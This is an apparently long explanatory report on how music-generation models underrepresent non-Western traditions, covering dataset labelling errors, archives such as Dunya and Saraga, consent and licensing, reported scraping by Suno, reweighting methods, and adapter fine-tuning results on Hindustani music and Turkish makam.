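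Altered copies of existing recordings can't fill these gaps. Melechovsky and colleagues' MusicBench dataset expands an earlier collection of about 5,000 clips to 37,000 by adding altered versions, but the proportions remain skewed, with Asian music at 2.6%. Sampling scarce recordings more often during training has a similar limit, because it gives them more weight but adds no new music.

### What the label "world music" discards

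In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta and colleagues recommend documentation modeled on a datasheet, a standard set of questions that a dataset's creators answer about its contents and origins. The documentation covers who played what, where and with whose permission, as well as recording conditions and playing style. For a performance of Bhairavi, a useful record would also name the raga, the tala, the tempo and the performer's school, and mark where the unaccompanied opening ends and the drumming begins.

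A tag such as "world music" omits nearly all of this detail. In an archive of 200 equally common ragas, knowing the raga would provide log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, of information about a recording, while "world music" would provide none because it applies to all 200. Mehta and colleagues observe that Western dance music has labels as specific as "melodic house", while whole continents share one tag.

Detailed labels can also contain errors. *Music for All* turned Dunya's metadata into captions by inserting the mode, rhythm and instruments into sentence templates. One example caption describes music in "Aksak makam" and "Hicaz usul", but Hicaz is a makam (mode) and aksak is an usul (rhythm). Another pairs "Aksak makam" with the usul fahte, which gives the music two rhythms and no mode. The mistake may affect only the printed examples. If it also got into the training captions, the model would have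 learned to associate Hicaz with rhythm instead of mode, and an audit that counts hours of music would not have revealed the error.

Labels for whole performances can also be inaccurate when developers apply them to short clips. A Hindustani performance commonly begins with a slow exploration of the raga, without tala. If a 30-second clip from that opening inherited the label "teental" from the full recording, the caption would be wrong, and training on it would slightly push the model to associate teental with music that has no beat.

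### Dunya and Saraga

Dunya and Saraga are among the best examples of collections whose labels describe music in a tradition's own terms. Dunya is part of CompMusic, a computational music research project, and covers Hindustani, Carnatic, Turkish makam, Arab Andalusian and Beijing opera music. Researchers can retrieve its audio and metadata through a programming interface. Saraga builds on CompMusic and offers annotated recordings of Indian art music. Mehta and colleagues report that the part they used for *Music for All* contains 50 hours of audio. The two collections gave them the raga, tempo and instruments for Indian recordings and the makam, usul and instruments for Turkish ones.

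Even these archives yield less training audio than they hold. After cutting the recordings into clips of at most 30 seconds, the team had 23 hours of Hindustani music and 121 hours of Turkish makam. They set aside a fifth for testing, with training and test clips taken from different songs. This left 19 hours of Hindustani music and 97 hours of makam for training, compared with the 20,000 hours used to train MusicGen.

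The main expense in expert labelling is the experts' time. If a musician could verify the mode, rhythm and instruments of each recording in a single hearing, Dunya's 1,300 hours would take 33 working weeks of 40 hours and cost 39,000 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. The 340,000 hours that Huang and colleagues captioned automatically for Noise2Music would take one person 170 years and cost about 10 million dollars. Marking every cycle or phrase would require repeated hearings and cost several times more. A large company could easily pay to have one tradition labelled, but it may have more trouble finding enough people who can reliably tell 200 ragas apart.

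Saraga has a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use, so a company can't simply add it to a paid product. This protects the musicians from one kind of exploitation, but it also leaves some of the most carefully documented recordings available to research models but not to the products that most people use.

Many traditions have no comparable archive. *Leveraging small datasets for ethical and responsible AI music making* (Bryan-Kinns, Wszeborowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on Original Pilipino Music, a broad category of commercial music from the Philippines. The researchers wanted to classify its subgenres as a step towards generating it, but found that metadata were often missing or poor. People also disagree about what the category covers. Some include any pop, rock or hip-hop composed in the Philippines, while others include only music with strong elements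 of older styles such as kundiman and harana. The situation is worse for indigenous Philippine music. Public agencies and universities keep databases of sounds, but these typically lack complete tracks.

### Small datasets and the musicians who use them

Musicians without access to large archives might work with small ones. *Reducing Barriers to the Use of Marginalised Music Genres in AI* (Bryan-Kinns and Li, 2024) describes a four-month project between the United Kingdom and China that explored this. The researchers interviewed seven experts, held a workshop with 37 participants at Tsinghua University in Beijing and commissioned a piece of music. The composer used a database of Chinese instrument sounds and RAVE, a compact model for transforming and synthesising sound.

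RAVE and similar models work more like instruments than text-to-music services. A musician steers the sound by moving through the model's compressed representation or by playing into the model live. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that such models learn from hours of audio rather than tens of thousands of hours, and can run on a laptop. A musician can therefore train one without the recordings leaving the studio. But the musician must supply the melody and form, because the model does not represent ragas or take text prompts.

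Participants in the UK–China project listed obstacles at every stage, including the cost of collecting music, the need for both musical and technical skills, and the difficulty of encoding traditions that people pass on by ear. They suggested fine-tuning large models on small datasets, adding synthetic examples and compressing recordings to their most important features. They also believed working with small datasets strengthens the representation of marginalised cultures. Bryan-Kinns and Li conclude that no single model will be able to handle the full variety of the world's music.

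The musicians gained mostly contacts, ideas and one finished composition. The project didn't compare a model before and after adding a small dataset, or measure whether musicians could do anything new with one. The participants' belief that such work reduces bias therefore still needs to be tested in an experiment.

Bryan-Kinns, Wszeborowska and colleagues held a larger workshop in London in July 2024, with 70 people attending in person and 78 registered online. It produced more concrete examples, including Clastic Music, a project that modelled drum patterns listeners can feel at the original tempo, at half speed or at double speed. Its creators built several small datasets of these rhythms, designed their own network and released a full album. The album is evidence that artists can make satisfying work with little data, but it doesn't show that a general music generator would learn the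 same rhythms from the same recordings. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues also warn that fine-tuned models deteriorate quickly as the target style moves away from the original training music.

### Scraping and filtering

Commercial developers can avoid the slow work of collection by copying music from the internet. In July 2026 a hacker gave journalists access to source code from Suno, apparently written in 2023 and 2024. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* lists the hours that comments in the code attribute to each source, including 152,162 hours labeled as tagged YouTube Music audio, another 113,879 hours from YouTube Music and 62,117 hours from the stock library Pond5. The listed sources total about 382,000 hours, assuming no overlap. Suno said the code was outdated and no longer in use, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Hack Exposes Massive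 Scraping of YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* (2026).

A collection of this size could well contain more Hindustani music than Dunya does, because YouTube hosts almost anything people upload. But the figures aren't broken down by region or tradition, so nobody outside the company can check. The only source whose musical content is fairly clear is the International Music Score Library Project, which is devoted largely to public-domain Western classical music. It supplied 19,514 hours, fifteen times as much as all of Dunya.

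Filters may then remove some of the variety. Suno has stated in court proceedings that it trained on essentially all openly accessible music files "of reasonable quality". A field recording made with a single microphone, with wind and conversation in the background, could fail a quality filter that a studio track would pass. The leaked code also contains a reference to filtering out "non-music", and a detector trained mostly on songs with instruments might mistake chanting for speech. There seems to be no published evidence on how many field recordings any music generator's filters discard.

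Filtering recordings by a single worldwide popularity threshold would exclude much African music, but also much European music. *Missing Melodies*, by Mehta and colleagues, compares YouTube views for the 50 most-viewed songs from several regions. The American songs averaged about 3 billion views each, the Latin American songs 1.7 billion, the African songs 90 million and the European songs 48 million. A worldwide threshold would also favour recent hits over ritual, rural and classical music within each region. Separate regional thresholds would fix the imbalance between regions but not the preference for hits.

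Developers could measure all of this with little extra work, because they already know which files a filter rejects. For recordings with a known origin, they could publish the share that passes, by region and by type of recording. If 90% of studio tracks pass but only 30% of field recordings do, the developer could listen to a sample of the rejected files and decide whether they are too noisy for training.

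### Licensed catalogues

Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained its newest model, v6, from scratch on different data from its predecessors, according to its chief product officer, Jack Brody. The sources are the Warner and BMG catalogues, music licensed from the distributor Believe, and data from users. The training data contain nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno over its earlier models. In its response to their lawsuit, Suno admitted that it had obtained YouTube audio for training.

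Training on a few licensed catalogues probably exposes a model to a narrower range of music than training on the open internet. Archives, field recordings and self-published local music are outside these catalogues and need separate agreements. Large labels own regional catalogues, but they tend to record what sells. Their metadata identify performers and songwriters so they can be paid, and may well omit musical details such as the raga.

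Believe could widen the range again. Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, presents the company as a partner of independent artists and labels around the world. Its TuneCore service lets musicians release their own recordings, so a sarangi player without a label could take part. It is unclear how much of this music went into v6, which Suno released one day after announcing the partnership on September 8, 2026. Believe's founder, Denis Ladegaillerie, has promised that no track will go into the v6 models without a double opt-in by the artist, according to Takuya Studio's *Le consentement d'abord chez Believe et TuneCore* (2026). If each artist must first agree, coverage will depend on who hears about the offer, understands the terms and finds them attractive.

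User preference data may counteract the licensed recordings. Suno generates two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. The company says it learns what people enjoy from these preferences, not from audio that users upload. If users who don't know the raga Bhairavi choose the version with a familiar chord progression, training on their choices rewards the model for departing from the raga, even when the licensed recordings are correct.

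Nobody appears to have measured the net effect of licensing. Suno retired its earlier models when it released v6, so researchers can no longer generate new tracks from them through the service. They could still run the GlobalDISCO prompts on v6 and compare the regional scores with those of v4. This would show whether some regions had fallen behind while others improved, but it would not isolate the effect of licensing, because the model has changed in other ways too.

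### Consent and community control

A licence from a record company settles who may copy a recording, but other people may have a claim to the music. *GOAT* (2025), a dataset of guitar recordings with matching tablature, paid its contributors and obtained their agreement after telling them how others might use the data. Because the guitarists played covers of popular songs, the project still didn't own all the rights, so it offers the data only for research and on request. An archive of old field recordings will face greater difficulties, because the singers may be dead, their families may be hard to trace and the collector's notes may not mention permission.

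Some performers also consider their music to belong to a group. Communities may restrict ceremonial songs to initiates, to one gender or to a particular season. *Who Gets Heard?* recommends getting the community's consent and labelling recordings of such songs to prevent casual misuse. One singer's signature would not be enough, and it may be difficult to determine who can speak for the group.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance in 2019. These general principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For a music collection, authority to control would mean that the community decides whether a developer may train on its songs, under what conditions and for which products. Collective benefit would require that the community gain something as a group, such as an archive it can use, in addition to any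 fees for individual performers.

Communities can attach such conditions to recordings with Traditional Knowledge Labels, which the organisation Local Contexts provides. The labels can mark material as sacred, seasonal or closed to commercial use. They are guidance on how to treat a recording and don't have the legal force of a licence. They also work only if the metadata stays attached to the file. If a scraper downloads only the audio, it leaves the label behind, and the developer can't tell from the sound that the song was restricted.

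Once a community withdraws a recording from an archive, visitors can no longer hear it, but deleting a recording from a training set doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which is expensive for a large model. A right to withdraw is therefore much more useful before training than afterwards, and an agreement should specify whether later versions of the model may use the recording.

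Paying rights holders in proportion to the hours they supply could reproduce the imbalance that the developer is trying to correct. If a developer divided 10 million dollars this way and the hours followed the *Music for All* table, about 27,000 dollars would go to rights holders for African music and 5.9 million to those for European music. A fixed minimum for each tradition, or payment for labelling as well as for recordings, would give small communities a better reason to take part, but the developer would have to pay far more per hour for their music than for pop.

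Large rights holders can also gain leverage by suing. Music Business Worldwide's list of plaintiffs in cases against Suno includes Universal and Sony, the collecting societies of Germany, Denmark and Canada, and a music publisher seeking damages that could reach a billion dollars. The German society won its case in July 2026. Village musicians whose songs appear in a scraped YouTube video are in a much weaker position, especially if no company registered the recording. If licensing develops mainly through lawsuits and settlements, developers will make their first agreements with those who can afford lawyers.

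### Inclusion as extraction

Some critics object to adding marginalised traditions to training data at all. They argue that a technology company that does so takes something valuable from people with little power and sells imitations of it, possibly in competition with the same musicians. In their view, a more accurate model would do more harm, because its output would be a better substitute for hiring a player. The argument draws on the history of collecting. Mehta and colleagues note in *Missing Melodies* that colonisation favoured those who controlled technology, and that local music from countries such as Turkey, Brazil and Peru has gained recognition only after Western companies reissued it.

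Supporters of inclusion reply that leaving a tradition out doesn't protect it from misrepresentation. A user can still type "Bhairavi", and the model will return something that listeners and students may take for the real thing. But a developer could prevent this harm without new recordings by having the interface decline such requests, as *Missing Melodies* recommends for traditions a model hasn't learned.

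Consent and payment can turn extraction into trade for an established artist who can compare offers and refuse them. They do this less well when the fee is small and an artist who refuses is left out of a system that may shape what audiences hear. Individual agreements also leave out everyone else in the tradition. If one sarangi player sells fifty hours of recordings, every other sarangi player may have to compete with the resulting model without having agreed to it.

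Giving musicians control over the finished model meets the objection more directly. *Missing Melodies* points to Masakhane, a community-driven, open-source effort to build language data and tools, as an example for music. Musicians could likewise collect and label their own recordings, decide who may train on them, and keep a small model for their own use. But a small model used by a few ensembles won't change what Suno produces when somebody in another country asks for Indian music.

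The objection is therefore strongest against scraping and weakest where a tradition's own musicians ask for inclusion and can set the terms. It is not known how many musicians would ask. Participants in the UK–China project favoured more work on marginalised music, but people who attend a workshop on AI and music are likely to be more interested in the subject than musicians in general. To find out for one tradition, a developer can ask its teachers, performers and archives before collecting anything, and accept that some will refuse.

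## Reweighting the training data

A developer who has gathered and labelled the available recordings can still choose how much each one counts in training. In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta and colleagues recommend reweighting and balanced sampling to keep models from overfitting to dominant genres. Reweighting costs little because it needs no new recordings, only a label that assigns each recording to a group. A few experiments have tested reweighting on music models, with discouraging results so far, but none measured whether a generator got better at a tradition with few recordings.

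### Drawing more often or weighting the error

A training program draws batches of clips, measures the model's error on each batch (the loss) and adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose a group supplies a share *p* of the clips and the developer wants it to have a share *q* of the training. The program can either draw the group's clips with probability *q*, or draw all clips in their natural proportions and multiply the group's loss by *q*/*p* and the loss on other clips by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). On average, both methods adjust the model in the same direction, because *p* × *q*/*p* = *q* and the other clips' share likewise becomes 1 − *q*.

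Weighting the loss affects training less evenly than drawing clips more often. If African music makes up 0.27% of the clips, only about one in six batches of 64 clips contains any. To make African music count for a ninth of the training, the developer would multiply its loss by 42, so the model would make one very large adjustment and then several based only on other music. Many training programs also cap the size of each adjustment, which would cancel part of the weight. Drawing African clips more often avoids both problems by putting about seven of them in every batch.

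How clips are grouped into batches may matter too. According to *UT-AISTimprt submission for ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Academic Text-to-Music Generation* (2026), small generators trained on little data improved when each batch came from a single cluster of similar examples. The rationale was that model updates from very different examples can interfere with each other.

### The power rule

A common rule for choosing the shares raises each group's hours to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

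share of group *g* = *h*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>*a*</sup> / Σ *h*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's hours, and the sum runs over all groups. At *a* = 1 the groups keep their natural shares, and at *a* = 0 they all get the same share. The table applies the rule to the regional hours that Mehta and colleagues counted for *Music for All*. The figures in brackets are the factors by which reweighting would change how often the program draws each recording.

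| Region | Power 1 | Power 0.5 | Power 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 59.1% | 36.6% (0.62) | 11.1% (0.19) |
| East Asian | 26.5% | 24.5% (0.93) | 11.1% (0.42) |
| American | 8.9% | 14.2% (1.6) | 11.1% (1.3) |
| Latin American | 3.1% | 8.4% (2.7) | 11.1% (3.6) |
| South Asian | 0.86% | 4.4% (5.1) | 11.1% (13) |
| Central Asian | 0.55% | 3.5% (6.4) | 11.1% (20) |
| Oceanian | 0.40% | 3.0% (7.5) | 11.1% (27) |
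| Middle Eastern | 0.36% | 2.9% (7.9) | 11.1% (30) |
| African | 0.27% | 2.5% (9.2) | 11.1% (42) |

At power 0.5, the program would draw each African recording about nine times as often as before, but African music would still make up only 2.5% of the training. Not every group's share moves steadily in one direction as the power falls, since the American share rises to 14% at power 0.5 and falls back to 11% at power 0.

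Some developers use the same number of examples from every group. *UniMoE-Audio* (2025), which describes a model for speech and music, used 15,000 examples from each of two speech tasks and two music tasks in its later training stages, because the raw data contained far more speech than music. This is the power rule with an exponent of 0, applied to tasks instead of cultures.

A developer can also trim the common groups and keep the rare ones whole. *PolyGen* (2026) does this with image captions. If a concept appears more than 30 times, the algorithm keeps each appearance with a probability of 30 divided by the count. This and removing duplicates cut 100 million captions to 13.1 million. A similar cap of 100 hours per region would raise the African share of the regional hours to 4.2% without repeating any recording, but it would discard 94% of the music.

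### What the extra weight costs

The 27.5 hours of African music in the table would make 3,300 clips of 30 seconds. If a training run is long enough to use every clip ten times under natural sampling, it would use each African clip 92 times at power 0.5 and about 420 times at power 0. With that much repetition, a model may memorise the recordings instead of learning the style. A singer who agreed to training may not have agreed to a system that reproduces the performance. The Fréchet Audio Distance wouldn't expose the problem, since a copy lies very close to a real recording. Developers can search the output for near-copies of training clips, and they can limit how often the program uses any one recording, even when the power rule would result in more repeats.

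Reweighting reduces training on the majority styles. In the same run, the program would use each European clip about six times at power 0.5 and only twice at power 0. This may do little harm to pop, which has plenty of similar recordings, but a regional weight reduces training just as much for small European traditions such as Sardinian polyphony.

Labelling errors can also undo much of the benefit. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the European recordings as African, it would add 61 hours to the 27.5 real ones, and 69% of the draws meant for African music would select European recordings. At power 0, the boost for real African recordings would fall from 42 times to 13. As with entropy, the results also depend on how the regions are defined. Splitting Europe into two equal regions would raise its combined share at power 0.5 from 37% to 45%.

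Region is also a crude label for a musical tradition. If most of the hours of African music came from one popular style, that style would get most of the extra weight, which could strengthen a stereotype. Weighting by tradition would be better, but few recordings are labeled by tradition.

### Setting the weights during training

The power rule is based on the assumption that the groups with the fewest hours need the most help. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights from the model's errors instead. It aims to minimise the loss of the worst-served group rather than the average loss. After each batch, the program multiplies every group's weight by e<sup>*ηL*</sup>, where *L* is the group's loss and *η* sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two groups have equal weights and losses of 2 and 3, an *η* of 0.1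 changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. The second group's weight continues to grow as long as its loss stays higher.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested the method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). On one language task and two image tasks, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only when combined with strong measures against overfitting. Without them, large networks fit the training examples of every group almost perfectly, so the training losses no longer showed which group the model handled badly. A music generator could fit 27.5 hours of recordings just as closely. The program would then have to compute the losses on recordings held out from training, which leaves even fewer to train on.

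Group DRO also works poorly on music that is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to style. Wind and crowd noise on a field recording keep the loss high however well the model has learned the music, so the method could give most of the weight to the noisiest recordings. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in language models by training two small models. The first uses ordinary weights and serves as a reference. The second uses group DRO on the excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's. The data weights from the second run, averaged over training, then set the data mixture for a large model. Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models to set the mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. This raised the large model's average accuracy on a set of language tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the accuracy of ordinary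 training in 2.6 times fewer steps.

Excess loss can understate how much a model could still learn about scarce traditions. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 2.8 on ragas only because it has trained on so few of them. If the second model also has a loss of 2.8, the excess is zero, and DoReMi does not give ragas more weight. A reference model trained only on Hindustani music might give a better estimate of the achievable loss, if there were enough recordings to train one.

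No published work seems to test either method on cultural groups in a music generator. The closest example is *Instrumental Text-to-Music Generation with Auxiliary Conditioning Branches* (2026), which describes a model that learns to turn noise into music. Its training program divides the noise levels into 100 bins, keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and draws the bins with higher losses more often. The same code could track traditions instead if the clips were labeled by tradition.

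### UniVerse: reweighting in models that answer questions about music

The most direct evidence on reweighting for low-resource music comes from models that answer questions about recordings. For *UNIVERSE*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 113,023 dialogues about music. They searched a streaming service using 770 tags for traditional and regional genres, downloaded the tracks and had AI models transcribe the lyrics, describe the sound and write the dialogues. Languages are very unevenly represented, with 36,476 training examples for Spanish and 10 for Korean.

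They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni in several ways. For the reweighted version, they multiplied the loss for each language by (*N*/*n*)<sup>*α*</sup>, up to a maximum weight, where *n* is the number of examples in that language and *N* is the total. Below that maximum, a language's effective share is proportional to *n* × *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, or *n*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, which is the power rule with a power of 1 − *α*.

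They compared reweighting with preference training, which uses pairs of examples instead of single ones. In the text version, the model learns to favour a good answer about a clip over a bad one. In the audio version, the answer stays the same but the music changes, and the model learns to make the answer less likely when it doesn't fit the recording. Another method trains the model's internal states to match features of the audio. The test has 5,042 questions about 372 recordings, and the table gives the percentage each model answered correctly.

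| Training | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.9 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning with language weights | 41.8 | 51.9 |
| Language weights, then text preferences | 42.6 | 50.9 |
| Audio preferences | 45.7 | not used |
| Matching internal states to audio | 48.8 | 52.9 |

Reweighting raised the smaller model's score by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.5. Differences of this size are close to what chance would produce on about 5,000 questions, particularly as many of them share a recording. Preference training on text also made little difference. The methods that forced the smaller model to rely on the audio did much better. The best version of that model was also trained on the language-weighted data, so the reweighting may have helped.

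One reason for the weak effect may be that there was little imbalance in performance to correct. Across 25 languages, Zhou and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of training examples and accuracy, even after ordinary fine-tuning (0.26 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger one). With so few languages, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the smaller model's best version doubled its score on Danish recordings, from 25% to 51%, even though it had no Danish training examples to weight more heavily.

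Lyric language is also a poor substitute for musical tradition. Hindi lyrics occur in both film songs and Hindustani classical music, so giving Hindi more weight raises both. When a track had no language label, the program wrote its dialogue in English. If the weighting also defaults to English, an instrumental sitar recording would count as English, one of the most heavily represented languages, and receive less weight instead of more.

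These results may not carry over to generators. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about an unfamiliar song using general knowledge of melody and rhythm, but to generate a raga it needs melodic details that it can learn only from examples. Scarcity could therefore matter more in generation, and reweighting could help more. Memorisation would also do more damage, because a generator can output a recording from its training data.

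### Two tests on music generators

*XMusic* (2025) has the clearest comparison of sampling methods on a music generator, in this case one that writes MIDI notes rather than audio. The training collection had 108,023 MIDI files, which annotators sorted into 11 emotions and six genres. One model was trained on the original collection, one on a version balanced by duplicating rare examples, and one on a version balanced by removing common ones, all for the same number of steps. Listeners ranked the results from 1 (best) to 3. The average rank was 1.46 for the original collection, 2.21 for duplication and 2.33 for removal.

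Balancing therefore made the music worse overall. The paper attributes the poor result for duplication to overfitting, and concludes from the result for removal that diversity matters more than balance. However, the listeners rated richness, correctness and structure across all the music and did not assess whether the rare categories had improved. A method that helps rare music but slightly harms common music could score worse on such a test and still do what its designers intended. The genres were also fairly balanced from the start.

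The other test involves an audio model that generates complete songs with vocals. The training data for DiffRhythm contained about twice as much English as Chinese music, and its Chinese songs often repeated or omitted lyrics. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained its successor, DiffRhythm+, on equal amounts of both. To measure the effect, they compared training sets with 1:1 and 1:2 ratios, each containing 120,000 hours of music. An automatic judge scored 100 songs in each language from 1 to 5.

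| Training data | Chinese songs scoring 3 or more | English songs scoring 3 or more | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 hours, 1:1 | 35 | 40 | 2.31 |
| 120,000 hours, 1:1 | 40 | 48 | 2.80 |
| 120,000 hours, 1:2 | 38 | 59 | 2.75 |

The balanced model's mean score was slightly higher, and Chen and colleagues present balance as an improvement. But the model produced only two more Chinese songs with a score of at least 3, and 11 fewer English ones. With 100 songs per language, even the drop in English could be chance. Doubling the amount of data raised the mean by 0.49, about ten times as much as balancing did. Both mixtures also had tens of thousands of hours of Chinese data, so the test provides little evidence about a tradition with 20 hours.

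### Balancing in recent song generators

Most other developers of song generators describe some form of balancing but don't test its effect separately. Alibaba trained WanSong on more than 6 million hours of songs. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the data were uneven in style, vocal gender and audio quality, so the team used a "fine-grained balancing strategy" at every stage. The report doesn't give the weights or compare the model with an unbalanced one. Its test songs are in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, and the genres it names are pop, funk, electronic dance music, rock, country and jazz.

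Reweighting can't restore recordings that a filter has removed. *ACE-Step* (Gong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained on about 100,000 hours of music in 19 languages, mostly English, after low-fidelity recordings and live performances were removed. Much of the recorded heritage of improvised traditions such as Hindustani music is live, so a filter like this excludes it. For the next version, described in *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), the team labelled 27 million samples in more than 50 languages. For the last training stage, they selected 2 million of these by quality within separate strata, so that the model wouldn't overfit to dominant musical forms. They didn't compare this with an unstratified selection, and their automatic tests used only Chinese and English prompts.

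YuE, another open model, added languages in stages. *YuE* (2025) reports that training began with English and Chinese, which dominated the collection and had relatively good recordings. The developers added other languages later, mixing two parts old data with one part new to avoid a sudden shift. They then selected 20,000 hours for the final stage, partly by play counts, likes and comments, which favours music that already has a large audience. They later fine-tuned the model on mixtures with more Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Listeners preferred its Korean songs for musicality in 55% of comparisons, against 50% for Suno v4, but its Japanese songs in only 52%, against 80% for Suno. No version with a different mixture exists for comparison, so the effect of the proportions is unknown.

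The YuE team noticed that the proportions of training data can change a model's style. They mixed in speech to train the model to follow lyrics. The model failed to follow them when there was too little speech, and too much made it good at rap but worse at genres that need singing. Too much of one kind of music could have a similar effect, so developers should check the model's output in neighbouring styles whenever they give one style more weight.

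Balancing the data at one stage may also have no effect at the next. The selection procedure in *Open-Qwen-Music* (2026) limits how much of the data can come from any one source, gender or language, but the language model that composes the music was trained only on 291,569 excerpts from English songs.

### An experiment that would settle the question

There seems to be no controlled test of whether reweighting improves a generator's output in an underrepresented tradition. Such a test would train the same model from scratch on the same labelled recordings, changing only the power (1, 0.5 or 0). The recordings could combine a large amount of pop with the 19 hours of Hindustani music and 97 hours of Turkish makam that Mehta and colleagues prepared for training. Training three times at each setting, from different random starting points, would show how much the results vary by chance. All nine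 runs should use the same number of steps and form batches in the same way.

Musicians would then identify the raga in each track, as in the listening test proposed earlier. At 100 tracks per model and 48 seconds per track, one musician could hear the tracks from all nine models in 12 hours. The researchers should also search all the output for near-copies of training recordings and have listeners rate the pop. To check whether a heavier weight makes the music less varied, they could measure the range of the output, as Keating and colleagues did for three existing generators.

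The experiment would be more useful if the researchers repeated it with 5, 20 and 97 hours of makam to see when repetition leads the model to copy recordings instead of learning from them. If power 0.5 helped with 97 hours but produced copies with 5, a developer with about 5 hours would know to collect more recordings before raising their weight.

The models could be small. YuE's developers ran most of their design experiments on a model with half a billion parameters, using 16 GPUs and about 100 billion tokens per run, which was enough to produce valid songs. Nine such runs would be a minor expense for a company that trains commercial generators, but a large one for most university groups. Isolating the effect of the data weights requires training from scratch. Further training of an existing model on one tradition is much cheaper, and more researchers have tried it.

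## Adapting a trained model to one tradition

A developer can train a finished model further on a single tradition. The common method that takes the least compute adds a small trainable module, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. Two related studies have tried this with Hindustani music and Turkish makam. The first found that, for one model, listeners preferred the adapted version on Hindustani music but the original on makam.

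### How an adapter works

Each layer of a music generator passes a long list of numbers to the next layer for every moment of the music. An adapter sits between two layers and changes that list in four steps. It first compresses the list, for example from 2,000 numbers to 100, by multiplying it by a matrix of trainable weights. Next it applies a simple curved function to each of the 100 numbers, so that it can learn more than straight-line relationships. A second matrix expands the result back to 2,000 numbers, and the adapter adds these to the original list. If *h* is the original list, the next layer receives

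*h* + *U f*(*D h*)

where *D* is the compressing matrix, *f* is the curved function and *U* is the expanding matrix.

The developer freezes the model's own weights, so training adjusts only *D* and *U*. In this example they contain 2 × 2,000 × 100 = 400,000 weights, while the whole model may have billions. If *U* starts at zero, the adapter adds nothing at first, so the model begins training with all its old abilities. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

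Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the matrices inside the layers instead. It freezes a matrix *W* and learns two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*. The model then uses *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 2,000 by 2,000, it has 4 million weights, but *B* and *A* together have only 64,000 when their narrow side is 16. After training, the developer can merge the change into the model by adding *sBA* to *W*. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) describes this merge in a language model that writes tunes in text notation. A merged model runs as fast as the original, but undoing the merge requires a copy of the old weights or of *B* and *A*.

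Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It can change the model more deeply, but it needs far more memory and produces a complete new model for each tradition. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for an adapter with 2 million weights. There seems to be no published comparison of all three methods on the same musical tradition.

### Four adapted models

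*Music for All* adapted both MusicGen and Mustango to each of two traditions, Hindustani music and Turkish makam. Mehta and colleagues used the 18.9 hours of Hindustani music and 97.2 hours of makam they had prepared from the Dunya and Saraga archives. The Hindustani recordings covered 41 ragas, with an average of about 28 minutes each, and the Turkish recordings covered 93 makams, with an average of about an hour each. The Hindustani captions gave the tempo but not the tala, so the models had no examples labelled as teental.

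The adapters had 2 million weights per model, about 0.1% of the total. The team put MusicGen's adapter after the last layer of its transformer, and Mustango's at the end of each of the three stages of its denoising network. They left out Mustango's chord and beat inputs, which suit neither tradition. Training took about 10 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs) for MusicGen and 12 hours on one for Mustango.

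The team then wrote 30 prompts per tradition. Ten prompts combined mode, rhythm and instruments in ways found in the training data, ten combined them in new ways, and ten blended the tradition with another genre, such as makam with electronic dance music. The team cut all the clips to ten seconds. Two listeners per tradition compared pairs of clips for overall appeal, instruments, melody, rhythm and creativity, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

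The table shows the share of comparisons that the adapted model should win against its original, based on the Elo ratings for overall appeal. It also gives the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) before and after adaptation.

| Model and tradition | FAD | All prompts | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustango, Hindustani | 6.36 → 5.18 | 68% | 79% | 65% | 34% |
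| Mustango, makam | 8.65 → 2.57 | 25% | 36% | 32% | 28% |
| MusicGen, Hindustani | 40.05 → 40.04 | 39% | 45% | 35% | 47% |
| MusicGen, makam | 39.65 → 39.68 | 58% | 53% | 39% | 52% |

Mustango's rating on Hindustani music rose from 1449 to 1577. The gain was largest for melody, at 214 points, which corresponds to winning 77% of comparisons. But on prompts that blended Hindustani music with other genres, its overall rating fell from 1553 to 1439. On makam, its rating over all prompts fell from 1527 to 1337, even though its FAD improved more than any other model's.

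### Why "8% improvement" misleads

Mehta and colleagues describe the Elo gains as an improvement of 8% for Mustango on Hindustani music and 4% for MusicGen on makam. These percentages have no clear meaning because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. The four ratings for each tradition average 1500, presumably the starting value. If every model had started at 500, the same votes would have given Mustango ratings of 449 and 577, an improvement of 29%. If they had started at 3000, the improvement would have been 4%. The difference of 128 points, and the 68% chance of winning that follows from it, would be the same.

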